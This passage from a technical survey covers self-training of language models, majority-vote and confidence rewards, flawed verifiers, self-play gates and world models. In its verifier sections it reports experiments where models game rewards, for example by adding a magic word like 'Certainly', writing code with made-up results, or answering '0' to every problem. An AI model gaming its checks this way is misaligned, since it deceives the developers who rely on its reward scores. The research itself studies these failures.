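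Suppose that half the articles in a training corpus say a bridge opened in 1911 and half say 1912, with nothing to favour either year. The model could write a million more articles, keep the ones with the highest probability and train on those. It might end up giving the same year every time, but that year would still have a one-half chance of being right. A person could settle the question by reading the plaque on the bridge, because the plaque carries information about the world that did not come through the model.

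The inequality has an odd consequence for games and mathematics. According to classical information theory, AlphaZero learned almost nothing beyond the rules it was given. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is plainly wrong and that the error comes from assuming the learner has unlimited computing power.

Their alternative measure, epiplexity, builds in a limit on computing time. For a dataset X, we look for the program P that runs within the limit and minimises

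|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of additional bits needed to specify the data. At the minimum, the first term is the epiplexity, meaning the structure that a learner with this much computing power can extract, and the second is what still looks random to that learner.

Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, shows the difference. A learner with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited one has to learn about the shapes that form and move across the grid, which aren't described in the rules. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator also comes from a short program, but its epiplexity is close to zero because a limited learner finds no pattern in it. So computation sometimes produces something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues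 add that even data with high epiplexity may not help with a particular task.

A vote among a model's own answers can use information in the same way. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single answer is usually wrong, but the most common answer among 64 attempts is right more than 99% of the time. The vote works because the model already gives the right answer more often than any other. A new model that gave the winning answer on its first attempt would be an improvement. But if the model gave one of the wrong answers 40% of the time and the right answer only 10%, the vote would choose that wrong answer just as reliably.

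### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-checking helps only if the answers a model keeps are better on average than the answers it writes. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The models judged their own solutions by giving a verdict directly, or by reasoning in writing first and then giving either a verdict or a score. The table shows the relative gap in per cent for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models. A negative number means filtering made the data worse.

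| Model size (weights) | Direct verdict | Reasoning, then verdict | Reasoning, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 4 billion | 4.55 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 |

The 14-billion-parameter model's verdicts did harm when it gave them directly but helped when it reasoned first, so the same model can judge well or badly depending on how a developer prompts it. A model's size doesn't reliably predict how well it judges either. The eigenvalue model that Feng and colleagues trained also had a slightly negative gap when it ranked candidates by its own probabilities.

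In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting as the reward in reinforcement learning. They expect this to help as long as the vote remains more accurate than a single answer. However, successful training reduces that advantage. In the example above, the vote is about 60 percentage points more accurate than a single answer at the start. Once training has raised the right answer's probability to 93%, the vote can add at most seven points.

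### Where majority voting leads

The most thorough study of such rewards, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), divides rewards that need no human-supplied answers into intrinsic and external ones. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Intrinsic rewards are signals that come from the model itself. Some measure the model's certainty, for example by the probability it gives to its own answer. Others measure agreement among several of its answers, as majority voting does.

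External rewards come from existing text or from tasks that are easier to check than to do. With existing text, the model predicts how a passage continues, and the passage shows whether the prediction was right. If a person wrote the passage, it is both human data and an outside signal. Finding an integral, an example of the second kind, may take ingenuity, but a program can test a proposed solution numerically at a few points. He and colleagues also put Absolute Zero's programming exercises among the tasks that are easier to check.

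Their main theorem concerns majority voting. The model answers a problem many times, and every attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. (The "majority" answer may have less than half the votes.) Let p be the probability of that answer. The training objective also penalises the model for moving away from its previous version, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that best meets this objective gives the majority answer a new probability of

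p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This is the same as multiplying the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each full update. Applied to the example with seven possible answers, the formula gives:

| Updates | Leading answer | Each of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 64% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 83% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 93% | 1.2% |

The formula contains no term for correctness. If the leading answer is right, the model quickly becomes reliable. If it is wrong, a right answer that started at 10% almost disappears after three updates.

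Real training takes one step in each round and covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that p still converges to 1, as long as the leading answer never changes and every step makes some progress. To check these assumptions, they trained the model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 attempts per step. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability, and after 50 steps all four had more than 98%.

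Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) note in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that training a model on exact samples from its own distribution produces no change on average. As with Jangjoo and colleagues' coin, a leading answer that starts at 40% would eventually take over in only about 40% of runs, whereas with a large enough vote in every round it would take over almost every time.

### The rise and fall of internal rewards

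He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority voting as the reward. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched, and sometimes beat, a model trained with the correct answers. Then its scores fell, although the voting reward kept rising.

They tried five internal rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of attempts per problem and the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Nearly every setting ended in decline. When they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the problems.

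The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting caused a gradual decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores about 0.00003. Rewards that average certainty over the tokens led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.

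Voting can also fail completely. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a three-billion-weight Qwen model trained on science questions by majority vote answered "0" to different problems. In a problem about how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, the model worked out the correct amount, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so the majority vote gave it the full reward.

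The theorem does not predict this failure because it treats each problem separately and assumes that the leading answer stays the same. Zero was probably not the model's first choice for a quantity of sugar. But all the problems share one set of weights, so training can lead the model to give the same answer to every problem, and that answer then wins every vote. Collapse in practice can therefore be worse than a model becoming certain of its first guesses.

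He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for certainty. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. In the other three, the preferred answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The early gains on competition problems are still real. In another test, He and colleagues trained the model on six problems for which the highest-reward attempt was usually wrong. The model became more confident in those errors, but it also began to answer two other problems correctly. The same two had improved in the earlier test, so the model probably already leaned towards their correct answers, and training only had to make it give them more consistently.

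The base model affects how long the gains last. With majority voting, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. A related Qwen model, already trained on reasoning from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, did not collapse during the run. He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, but this run neither confirms nor refutes that.

He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a quick test of base models. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, and finding that point seems to require knowing the answers.

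### Small sets of problems

Internal rewards appear to be safer when a developer uses them briefly on a few problems. He and colleagues repeated the majority-vote training with between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more it learned to earn the reward without solving the problems. The researchers think a small set mostly changes the model's answers to those particular problems, while a large set changes its behaviour generally.

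This makes internal rewards useful for test-time training, in which a model adapts to the problems it currently has to solve. When He and colleagues trained the model on 40 competition problems without their answers, its scores on those problems and on another competition rose and then levelled off.

A stable model can still learn wrong answers. In an extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which a model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model did better on other problems after training, but after 100 steps its majority answers to all 32 were wrong.

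### A proof that self-verification prevents collapse

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, seem to contradict these results. They prove that errors grow exponentially in a self-training loop without enough real data, but that a model can prevent collapse by filtering its output according to its internal confidence, even if all the training data are synthetic.

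The source of the confidence scores seems to explain this. According to Sumit and colleagues, the method generates several candidate answers to each prompt and scores them with the fixed base model. Because that model doesn't change, its judgements cannot drift from one round to the next. In majority-vote training, by contrast, the model that votes is also the one being trained, so errors from one round affect its judgements in the next.

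A frozen judge has much the same role as the original data in an accumulating loop. It can keep later models close to what the first one learned, as long as its confidence is a good guide to which answers resemble the real data. It cannot supply facts that the base model never had or reliably detect the base model's own confident mistakes. The theorem therefore gives some support to the view that old information can keep a loop stable, but it does not show that the loop can keep improving.

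In a follow-up, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, let the judge change. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. The theorem assumes that, for every prompt and in every round, the most probable answer has a probability of at least c and leads the runner-up by a margin γ, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between them. After enough rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts for which the top answer's probability is still below 1 − δ is at most about

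1 / (γ · δ · √(c · n)),

where n is the number of training examples per round. More examples therefore make the model decisive on a larger share of prompts.

The "top answer" here is the one the model itself ranks highest, which may be wrong. The paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". The process is nearly the same as in the theorem by He and colleagues, but here certainty counts as success even when the answer is wrong, which they count as failure. Concluding that self-rewarding produces correct answers also requires assuming that the model's top answers are usually correct, which neither theorem proves.

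Self-training can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are correct. Sumit and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy on the fifth of its answers it was most confident in fell from 87% to 80%. A filter that kept only those answers would have let in more mistakes after training than before.

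They also tried keeping the more confident half of the answers in each round. After correcting for the model's initial overconfidence, they found that its average confidence ended 4.6 percentage points above its accuracy. When they kept a random half instead, the two were almost equal. This was a single run with a simpler filter than the one in the 2025 theorem, so it does not test that method directly.

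### When the question contains its own check

He and colleagues give one experimental example of what they call an external reward. In the Countdown puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7, 25 and 50 and a target of 96, one solution is 50 + 25 + 3 × 7. A solution takes some searching to find but only simple arithmetic to check.

In this experiment, the model wrote solutions and then judged them in response to a second prompt, so the reward was an internal signal despite the label. This reward worked much better than one for certainty. The model's judgements became less accurate at first, as training favoured wrong solutions that it would accept, but their accuracy later recovered to more than half. The true success rate kept rising. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version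 learned with only one of the two checking prompts that He and colleagues tried.

Self-checking can work here because the question gives the numbers and the target, so the model needs only careful arithmetic to verify an answer. This is one small puzzle, but it suggests that the source of a signal matters less when the model can check soundly by itself. A program would still be safer, since training cannot change how it does arithmetic.

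*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the learner has to discover a hidden mechanism that generates the data. Closed-loop self-training ended at 53.8% accuracy, about where it began, and identified the mechanism exactly in only 2.1% of cases. With outside verification, accuracy reached 99.0% and the learner identified the mechanism in 87.5% of cases. The closed loop's conclusions remained consistent with the evidence it generated, but that evidence was not enough to identify the true mechanism.

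## How accurate an outside check must be, and where it must sit

Outside checks make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. Programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually in an unexpected format, notation or language. Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, and some have accepted a response consisting of a single colon.

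The pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than their number. A training loop can tolerate many random errors, but even a rare one can ruin it if the model learns to exploit it. It also matters whether the verifier checks only the model's answers or also the questions.

### A verifier that leans one way

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied verifiers with a consistent bias. In their theory, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth, θ_c, and accepts a generated example if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts:

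|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

Here x is the input, y is the generated answer, r sets how far the truth may lie from the estimate, and σ_c allows for random noise. The verifier only accepts or rejects examples, so the model never receives θ_c itself. The next model trains only on the accepted examples.

In the simplest case, the model has to learn a single number. Suppose the true average of some measurement is 10, and individual values scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier's estimate is 10.5, and a model fitted to too few real values starts at 9. In each round, the model generates a very large number of values around its current average. The verifier keeps those near 10.5, and their average becomes the next model's average. A strict verifier keeps values within 1 of its estimate, and a lenient one keeps values within 2.

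| Round | Model's average, strict verifier | Model's average, lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 10.11 | 9.51 |
| 2 | 10.39 | 9.79 |
| 3 | 10.47 | 9.97 |
| 4 | 10.49 | 10.10 |
| 5 | 10.50 | 10.19 |
| Long run | 10.50 | 10.50 |

Both models improve at first. With the lenient verifier, the model is almost exactly right after three rounds, but then it passes the true value and continues to 10.5. Yi and colleagues call this end point the verifier's "knowledge center". The verifier's strictness affects only how fast the model gets there. Without a verifier, the average would stay at 9 apart from random drift.

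Yi and colleagues prove the same for linear regression. After k rounds, the expected squared distance from the knowledge center is at most ρ²ᵏ times the squared starting distance, plus sampling error, where ρ is a constant below 1. The sampling error vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing.

Filtering improves the model only if the model's initial error is larger than the verifier's. An average fitted to n real values has an expected squared error of 1/n, and filtering eventually replaces that error with the verifier's, which is 0.5² = 0.25. The error of a model fitted to two real values falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while that of a model fitted to 25 values rises from 0.04 to 0.25. Filtering removes the random differences between models (their variance) but gives them all the verifier's bias.

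Yi and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained an image model on only 500 real digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. A second network estimated how likely each image was to be real, and they kept the top 10% for each digit. The images improved quickly, then levelled off at a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17 (lower means closer to real images). A model trained on all 60,000 real digits reached 17.56. Without filtering, the images became much worse.

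The strongest verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real digits, so information from them reached the image model through the verifier's decisions. With verifiers trained on fewer real digits, the images stopped improving sooner or got worse.

A second experiment used a language model with 135 million weights to summarise news articles for 15 rounds. In each round, Yi and colleagues kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. The scores rose and then levelled off, but stayed near the starting point without filtering. As in the similar test by Feng and colleagues, the verifier needed a human summary of every article.

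Even an unbiased verifier can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied linear regression with a verifier that measures every error exactly. When training updated only some of the model's weights, tightening the acceptance threshold reduced the final error at first, but then increased it because fewer examples passed. Some randomness in the generated answers also helped. If the model's error is much larger than this randomness, the verifier mostly accepts examples the model already fits well.

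### Random mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a verifier that makes mistakes at random. In the training method they studied, the model answers each problem several times, and training favours answers that score above the average for that problem. Let J be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If p is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer, then

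dp/dt = −η · J · p²(1 − p)² / σ(p),

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Every other factor is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. A verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, so the model still learns, only more slowly, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". When J is zero the model drifts, and when J is negative it unlearns what it knew. In their experiments, a three-billion-weight Qwen model learning to write Python changed direction at J = 0, as predicted.

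This allows a less accurate verifier than the breakdown point Feng and colleagues found, which also depends on how often the generator is wrong. Their learner copies whatever the verifier accepts, whereas here a correct answer only has to score better than other answers to the same problem.

Real training stops after a limited time, though, so a slower rate can mean a worse result. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Python model scored 20.8 with a clean verifier. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances.

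Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance for errors in the check. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems and reversed some of the test results. When they reversed all the results for a problem together, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached without noise, at noise rates up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%.

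Reversing every result for a problem ranks the best answers as the worst. If this happens with probability q, the average training signal still points the right way but has 1 − 2q of its full strength, or 60% when q is 20%. Errors on individual answers do more damage because they scramble the ranking. Reversing the results for 10% of individual answers reduced the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%.

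These experiments probably make noise look safer than it usually is. Real verifiers tend to repeat their mistakes, but Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the model was seldom trained on the same error twice. When they replaced the tests with a language-model judge, the model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-weight judge but only 70.4% with a four-billion-weight one. With the smaller judge, the true score then fell to 65.2% while the judge's ratings kept rising. Each result comes from a single run.

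### Mistakes that a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that was exact except for one deliberate flaw. Rejecting correct answers mostly just delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format. When it rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

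Wrongful acceptances did lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi tested a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start its responses that way and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the verifier instead accepted any response containing "python", the model learned to write code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. A flaw could cause collapse even if few responses triggered it at the start.

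The error rate alone predicted the damage poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, even though the one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers. One-sided errors probably push a model steadily in one direction, much like the biased verifier in the example of the average.

Egashira and colleagues also used a true verifier for some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough that progress was only delayed where it would otherwise have plateaued. To prevent collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept using the magic word.

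Wrong answer keys are another kind of repeated error. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used answer keys whose wrong entries came from the model's own mistakes, according to Gupta and Joshi. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was noisy and by 9.8 points when all of it was. These findings are consistent with those of Plesner and colleagues, because errors that match the model's own mistakes reinforce those mistakes, while fresh random errors tend to cancel out.

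Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one. In one of these studies, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but improvement in a Qwen model does not show that the verifier's decisions caused it.

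### Checking the questions

In self-play, the model also writes the questions, so errors can enter before it answers them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the check on questions from the reward for answers. In their loop, which resembles Absolute Zero, one four-billion-parameter Qwen model both writes and answers the questions.

1. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and states what it thinks the output will be.
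2. As in Absolute Zero, the program must run and give the same output twice before the exercise can enter the training pool. This check is the gate, and with it off, any exercise in a readable format can enter.
3. The solver sees the program and input and predicts the output 16 times.
4. The solver receives one of two rewards. A grounded reward compares each answer with Python's output, while a self-agreement reward is the share of the 16 answers that match it.
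5. The proposer earns more when the solver succeeds less often. A grounded proposer's reward measures success against Python's output, and an internal one measures it against the output that the proposer stated.

They repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy at predicting outputs. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language.

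| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Internal | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Internal | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Internal | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

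The model improved under every combination of rewards with the gate on, but every Python run collapsed with it off, even when Python's output determined both rewards. The proposer had begun writing programs whose output depended on chance or on details of how Python displays numbers, so there was no stable right answer to learn.

In the tiny language, a solver with a grounded reward did not collapse even without the gate, because the language cannot express an ambiguous program. This result shows that Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is sufficient without a gate depends on the environment. The loop needs questions with definite answers, and some environments guarantee those without a gate.

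Without the gate, the solver rewarded for self-agreement collapsed faster in Python when the proposer's reward was grounded, which looks paradoxical. Pu and colleagues think a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to converge on the same wrong output. But in the tiny language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18, so the effect may not generalize.

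### When the gate leaks

Pu and colleagues then let some failed programs through, using self-agreement for the solver and the internal reward for the proposer. At a leak rate of 0.05, the gate admitted one in twenty of the programs it should have rejected. The gap between the solver's self-agreement and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but the solver's accuracy on test programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668.

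Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, but only 0.004 at 0.40. The average over a broader set of tests did not reflect this collapse: at 0.40 it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 0.70, from 0.316 to 0.305.

A gate with a leak rate of 0.40 has a J of 0.6 on the measure that Rad and colleagues use, well within the range where a model should learn. Plesner and colleagues got good results with a J of only 0.4, which corresponds to their 30% noise rate. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, in which bad exercises in the training pool influence what the proposer writes next. Errors cannot spread this way when the set of problems is fixed.

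The comparison is only approximate because Rad and colleagues' J describes a verifier that judges answers, while the leaky gate judged questions. Nothing outside the model judged the solver's answers, so some of the fragility may come from the self-agreement reward rather than from self-play itself.

In another test, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then leaked at a rate of 0.05. At step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a gate that stayed strict throughout. Oddly, the late leak did much more harm than the same leak from the start, and differences between runs may explain some of this.

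The model eventually stopped improving, even with a strict gate. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's exercises qualified for the training pool. In the run with two grounded rewards, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, improved more slowly until about step 440 by reusing stored exercises, and then stalled. Letting more failed programs through did not help, because the shortage came mainly from a lack of exercises at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally bringing in tasks from outside.

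### Why self-agreement worked behind the gate

The self-agreement runs with the gate on are surprising, because He and colleagues found that such rewards eventually lead to collapse. In the runs where the proposer's reward was also internal, Python never checked the solver's answers. But the gate still provided an outside signal by removing programs without a fixed output. For the remaining programs, correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes probably lead to many, and a majority vote works under those conditions.

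This would work better for some kinds of questions than for others. A program and its input determine the output, so the solver needs no further facts. If the solver had to name the year of a treaty, a gate could confirm that the question had a single answer, but the solver might still give the same wrong year 16 times.

The runs may also have been too short to show a slow collapse. They lasted up to 700 steps, whereas the most stable setup He and colleagues tried collapsed after about 1,000. Both tasks involve predicting the output of short programs, and the model has only four billion weights. A larger model might start with better answers, but it might find ways to pass the gate without learning anything useful.

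Another option is to check the model's most common answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that uses this answer as the training label only if Lean can verify a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 when it was trained on correct answers. In another study, having correct labels for only 20% of the problems was enough to prevent collapse when researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

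### True theorems that teach nothing

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, show that correct answers to well-defined questions are not enough either. They aimed to prove as many of 3,323 formal theorems as possible, with Lean checking every proof. For each unsolved theorem, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one. The proposer received the highest reward when the solver proved the new theorem only occasionally. A fixed copy of the model, called the Guide, also scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity.

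Without the Guide, the proposer drifted towards long, artificial statements. More than 80% of them had conclusions joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver proved more of these new theorems than it did with the Guide, but fewer of the original ones.

The drift was striking, but it had only a small effect on how many theorems the system could solve. Bailey and colleagues estimated that, given unlimited training, the system would solve 67.1% of the original theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences smaller than 1.1% with caution, and this gap is only slightly larger.

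Showing the proposer what the solver still had to learn mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues stopped showing the proposer the unsolved theorems and also removed the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Stopping the proposer's training prevented the drift, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write. The solver could also hold the proposer back. If the solver's attempts became too uniform, it proved each theorem either every time or never, and the proposer earned no reward in either case.

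The Guide is a model, but people helped set the standard behind its scores. Bailey and colleagues read the generated theorems during a long trial run, noted their faults and revised the Guide's instructions. They expect a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping stones change as the solver improves.

### What happens to the verifier's errors

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, a position paper from Alibaba, give a general limit on how far a flawed verifier can mislead a developer. Let ε be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results the verifier reports and the true results, and let C be the largest possible size of a reward. Then

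true average reward ≥ measured average reward − C√(2ε).

For example, if C is 1 and ε is 0.02, the true average can be at most 0.2 below the measured one. To halve this maximum gap, the developer would have to reduce ε to a quarter of its value.

Ding and Wang conclude that a model can still collapse when its output is verified, but it drifts towards the outputs the verifier favours instead of repeating its own patterns. They see this as progress because a developer can measure an outside verifier's errors on separate test cases.

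The inequality limits how misleading the measured reward can be, but it does not show where training leads, so it does not prove that this drift will happen. The regression theorem by Yi and colleagues better supports the idea, though for a much simpler kind of model. The limit also depends on an accurate estimate of ε, which can change as the model learns. In the experiment with near misses, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. A developer therefore needs to keep testing the verifier on the model's latest output.

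### What a verifier cannot supply

A verifier only selects among the model's answers, so in the equation Rad and colleagues derived, nothing changes if the probability of a wrong answer is exactly 1. A very small chance of success is hardly better in practice. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being right and the model makes attempts in batches of 16, about one batch in 62,500 will contain a right answer.

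Good intermediate problems can improve these odds. The equation leaves this out because it treats each problem separately, while in a real model practice on one problem can help with another. Self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems in Bailey and colleagues' set that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, although it also had twice as many attempts. But the intermediate theorems came from the proposer, which had seen the unsolved ones, rather than from Lean.

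Checking answers for correctness also does not preserve their variety. Rad and colleagues find that even when training succeeds, the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the other correct answers.

Rare features can disappear in the same way, as glasses did in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' generated faces. A verifier that judged each face separately could correctly accept every face without glasses and miss the loss. One that counted glasses across the whole set would detect the loss but could not generate faces with glasses. In Yi and colleagues' digit experiment, the verifier made this kind of loss worse by rejecting too many of the digit shapes that were hard to generate.

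AlphaGo Zero's search noise could bring back neglected moves because the rules of Go specify every legal move. No such list exists for dialects, unusual hobbies or recent events, so if a model doesn't produce them, they have to come from stored data, people or new observations.

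## Facts that have to be measured: the physical world and human behaviour

A checker such as Lean can settle a question by calculation, but a model can only learn how a shirt will fall on a table, or whether a driver will give way at a junction, from observation. Collecting observations is also much slower than checking proofs. A robot that takes three minutes to fold a shirt can make only 20 attempts an hour.

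Researchers therefore try to get more out of each observation. One way is to train a world model, which predicts what will happen after a robot or game player takes a given action. The policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, can then practise on these predictions. But the policy is then learning from machine-made data, and small errors could build up until the predictions bear little relation to the real world.

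### How far ahead to imagine

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) worked out how long an imagined run can be before it does more harm than good. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that the whole run is right is 90% for 10 steps, 13% for 200 steps and less than 1% for 500 steps.

Short runs are more accurate, but if they all began at the start of a task, the policy would never practise the later parts. Janner and colleagues avoided this by starting each imagined run from a state that had really occurred. Their method repeats four steps:

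1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the results join a store of real experience.
2. The world model trains on that store.
3. Starting from randomly chosen states in the store, the policy and the world model generate many imagined runs of k steps.
4. The policy trains on the imagined runs.

The world model never trains on its own predictions, so its errors do not pass from round to round as they do in a replacing loop. A wrong prediction can still mislead the policy, but when the policy acts on it, the real result enters the store and helps correct the world model.

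The best run length depends on two kinds of error. Let ε_π measure how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the real data, and let ε_m measure how wrong the world model's one-step predictions are in the situations that the new policy reaches. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly below 1, and r is the largest possible reward for one step. After some simplification, the theorem is

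true total reward ≥ predicted total reward − (2r / (1 − γ)) · [γᵏ · ε_π / (1 − γ) + k · ε_m].

The first term in the square brackets is the error from relying on old experience, which shows where the previous policy went rather than where the new one will go. Longer imagined runs reduce this error. The second term is the error from wrong predictions, which grows with every step.

Another imagined step therefore improves the guarantee as long as γᵏ · ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the world model's error is half as large as the change in policy, and 11 steps if it is 90% as large. If the error is at least as large as the change, the best length is zero.

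This argument depends on evidence as well as proof. An earlier version of the theorem, which assumed that predictions get much worse whenever the policy changes, always gave zero as the best length. Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly the predictions deteriorated, and found that they did so more slowly when the world model had trained on more real data.

In tests on a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from runs that lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step runs kept much of the benefit, 200-step runs did worse, and 500-step runs were too inaccurate to be useful. On another walking task, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of a leading method without a world model after 3 million. The "real" environment was a physics simulator, so the tests did not involve faulty sensors or worn joints.

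Later work has kept the basic design. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), imagined steps often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the world model is reliable enough, but the real steps remain "essential anchors". *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adjusts the imagined runs based on an estimate of where the world model is accurate.

### Robots that practise

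In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes by learning from its own attempts. The company Physical Intelligence developed the robot's model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

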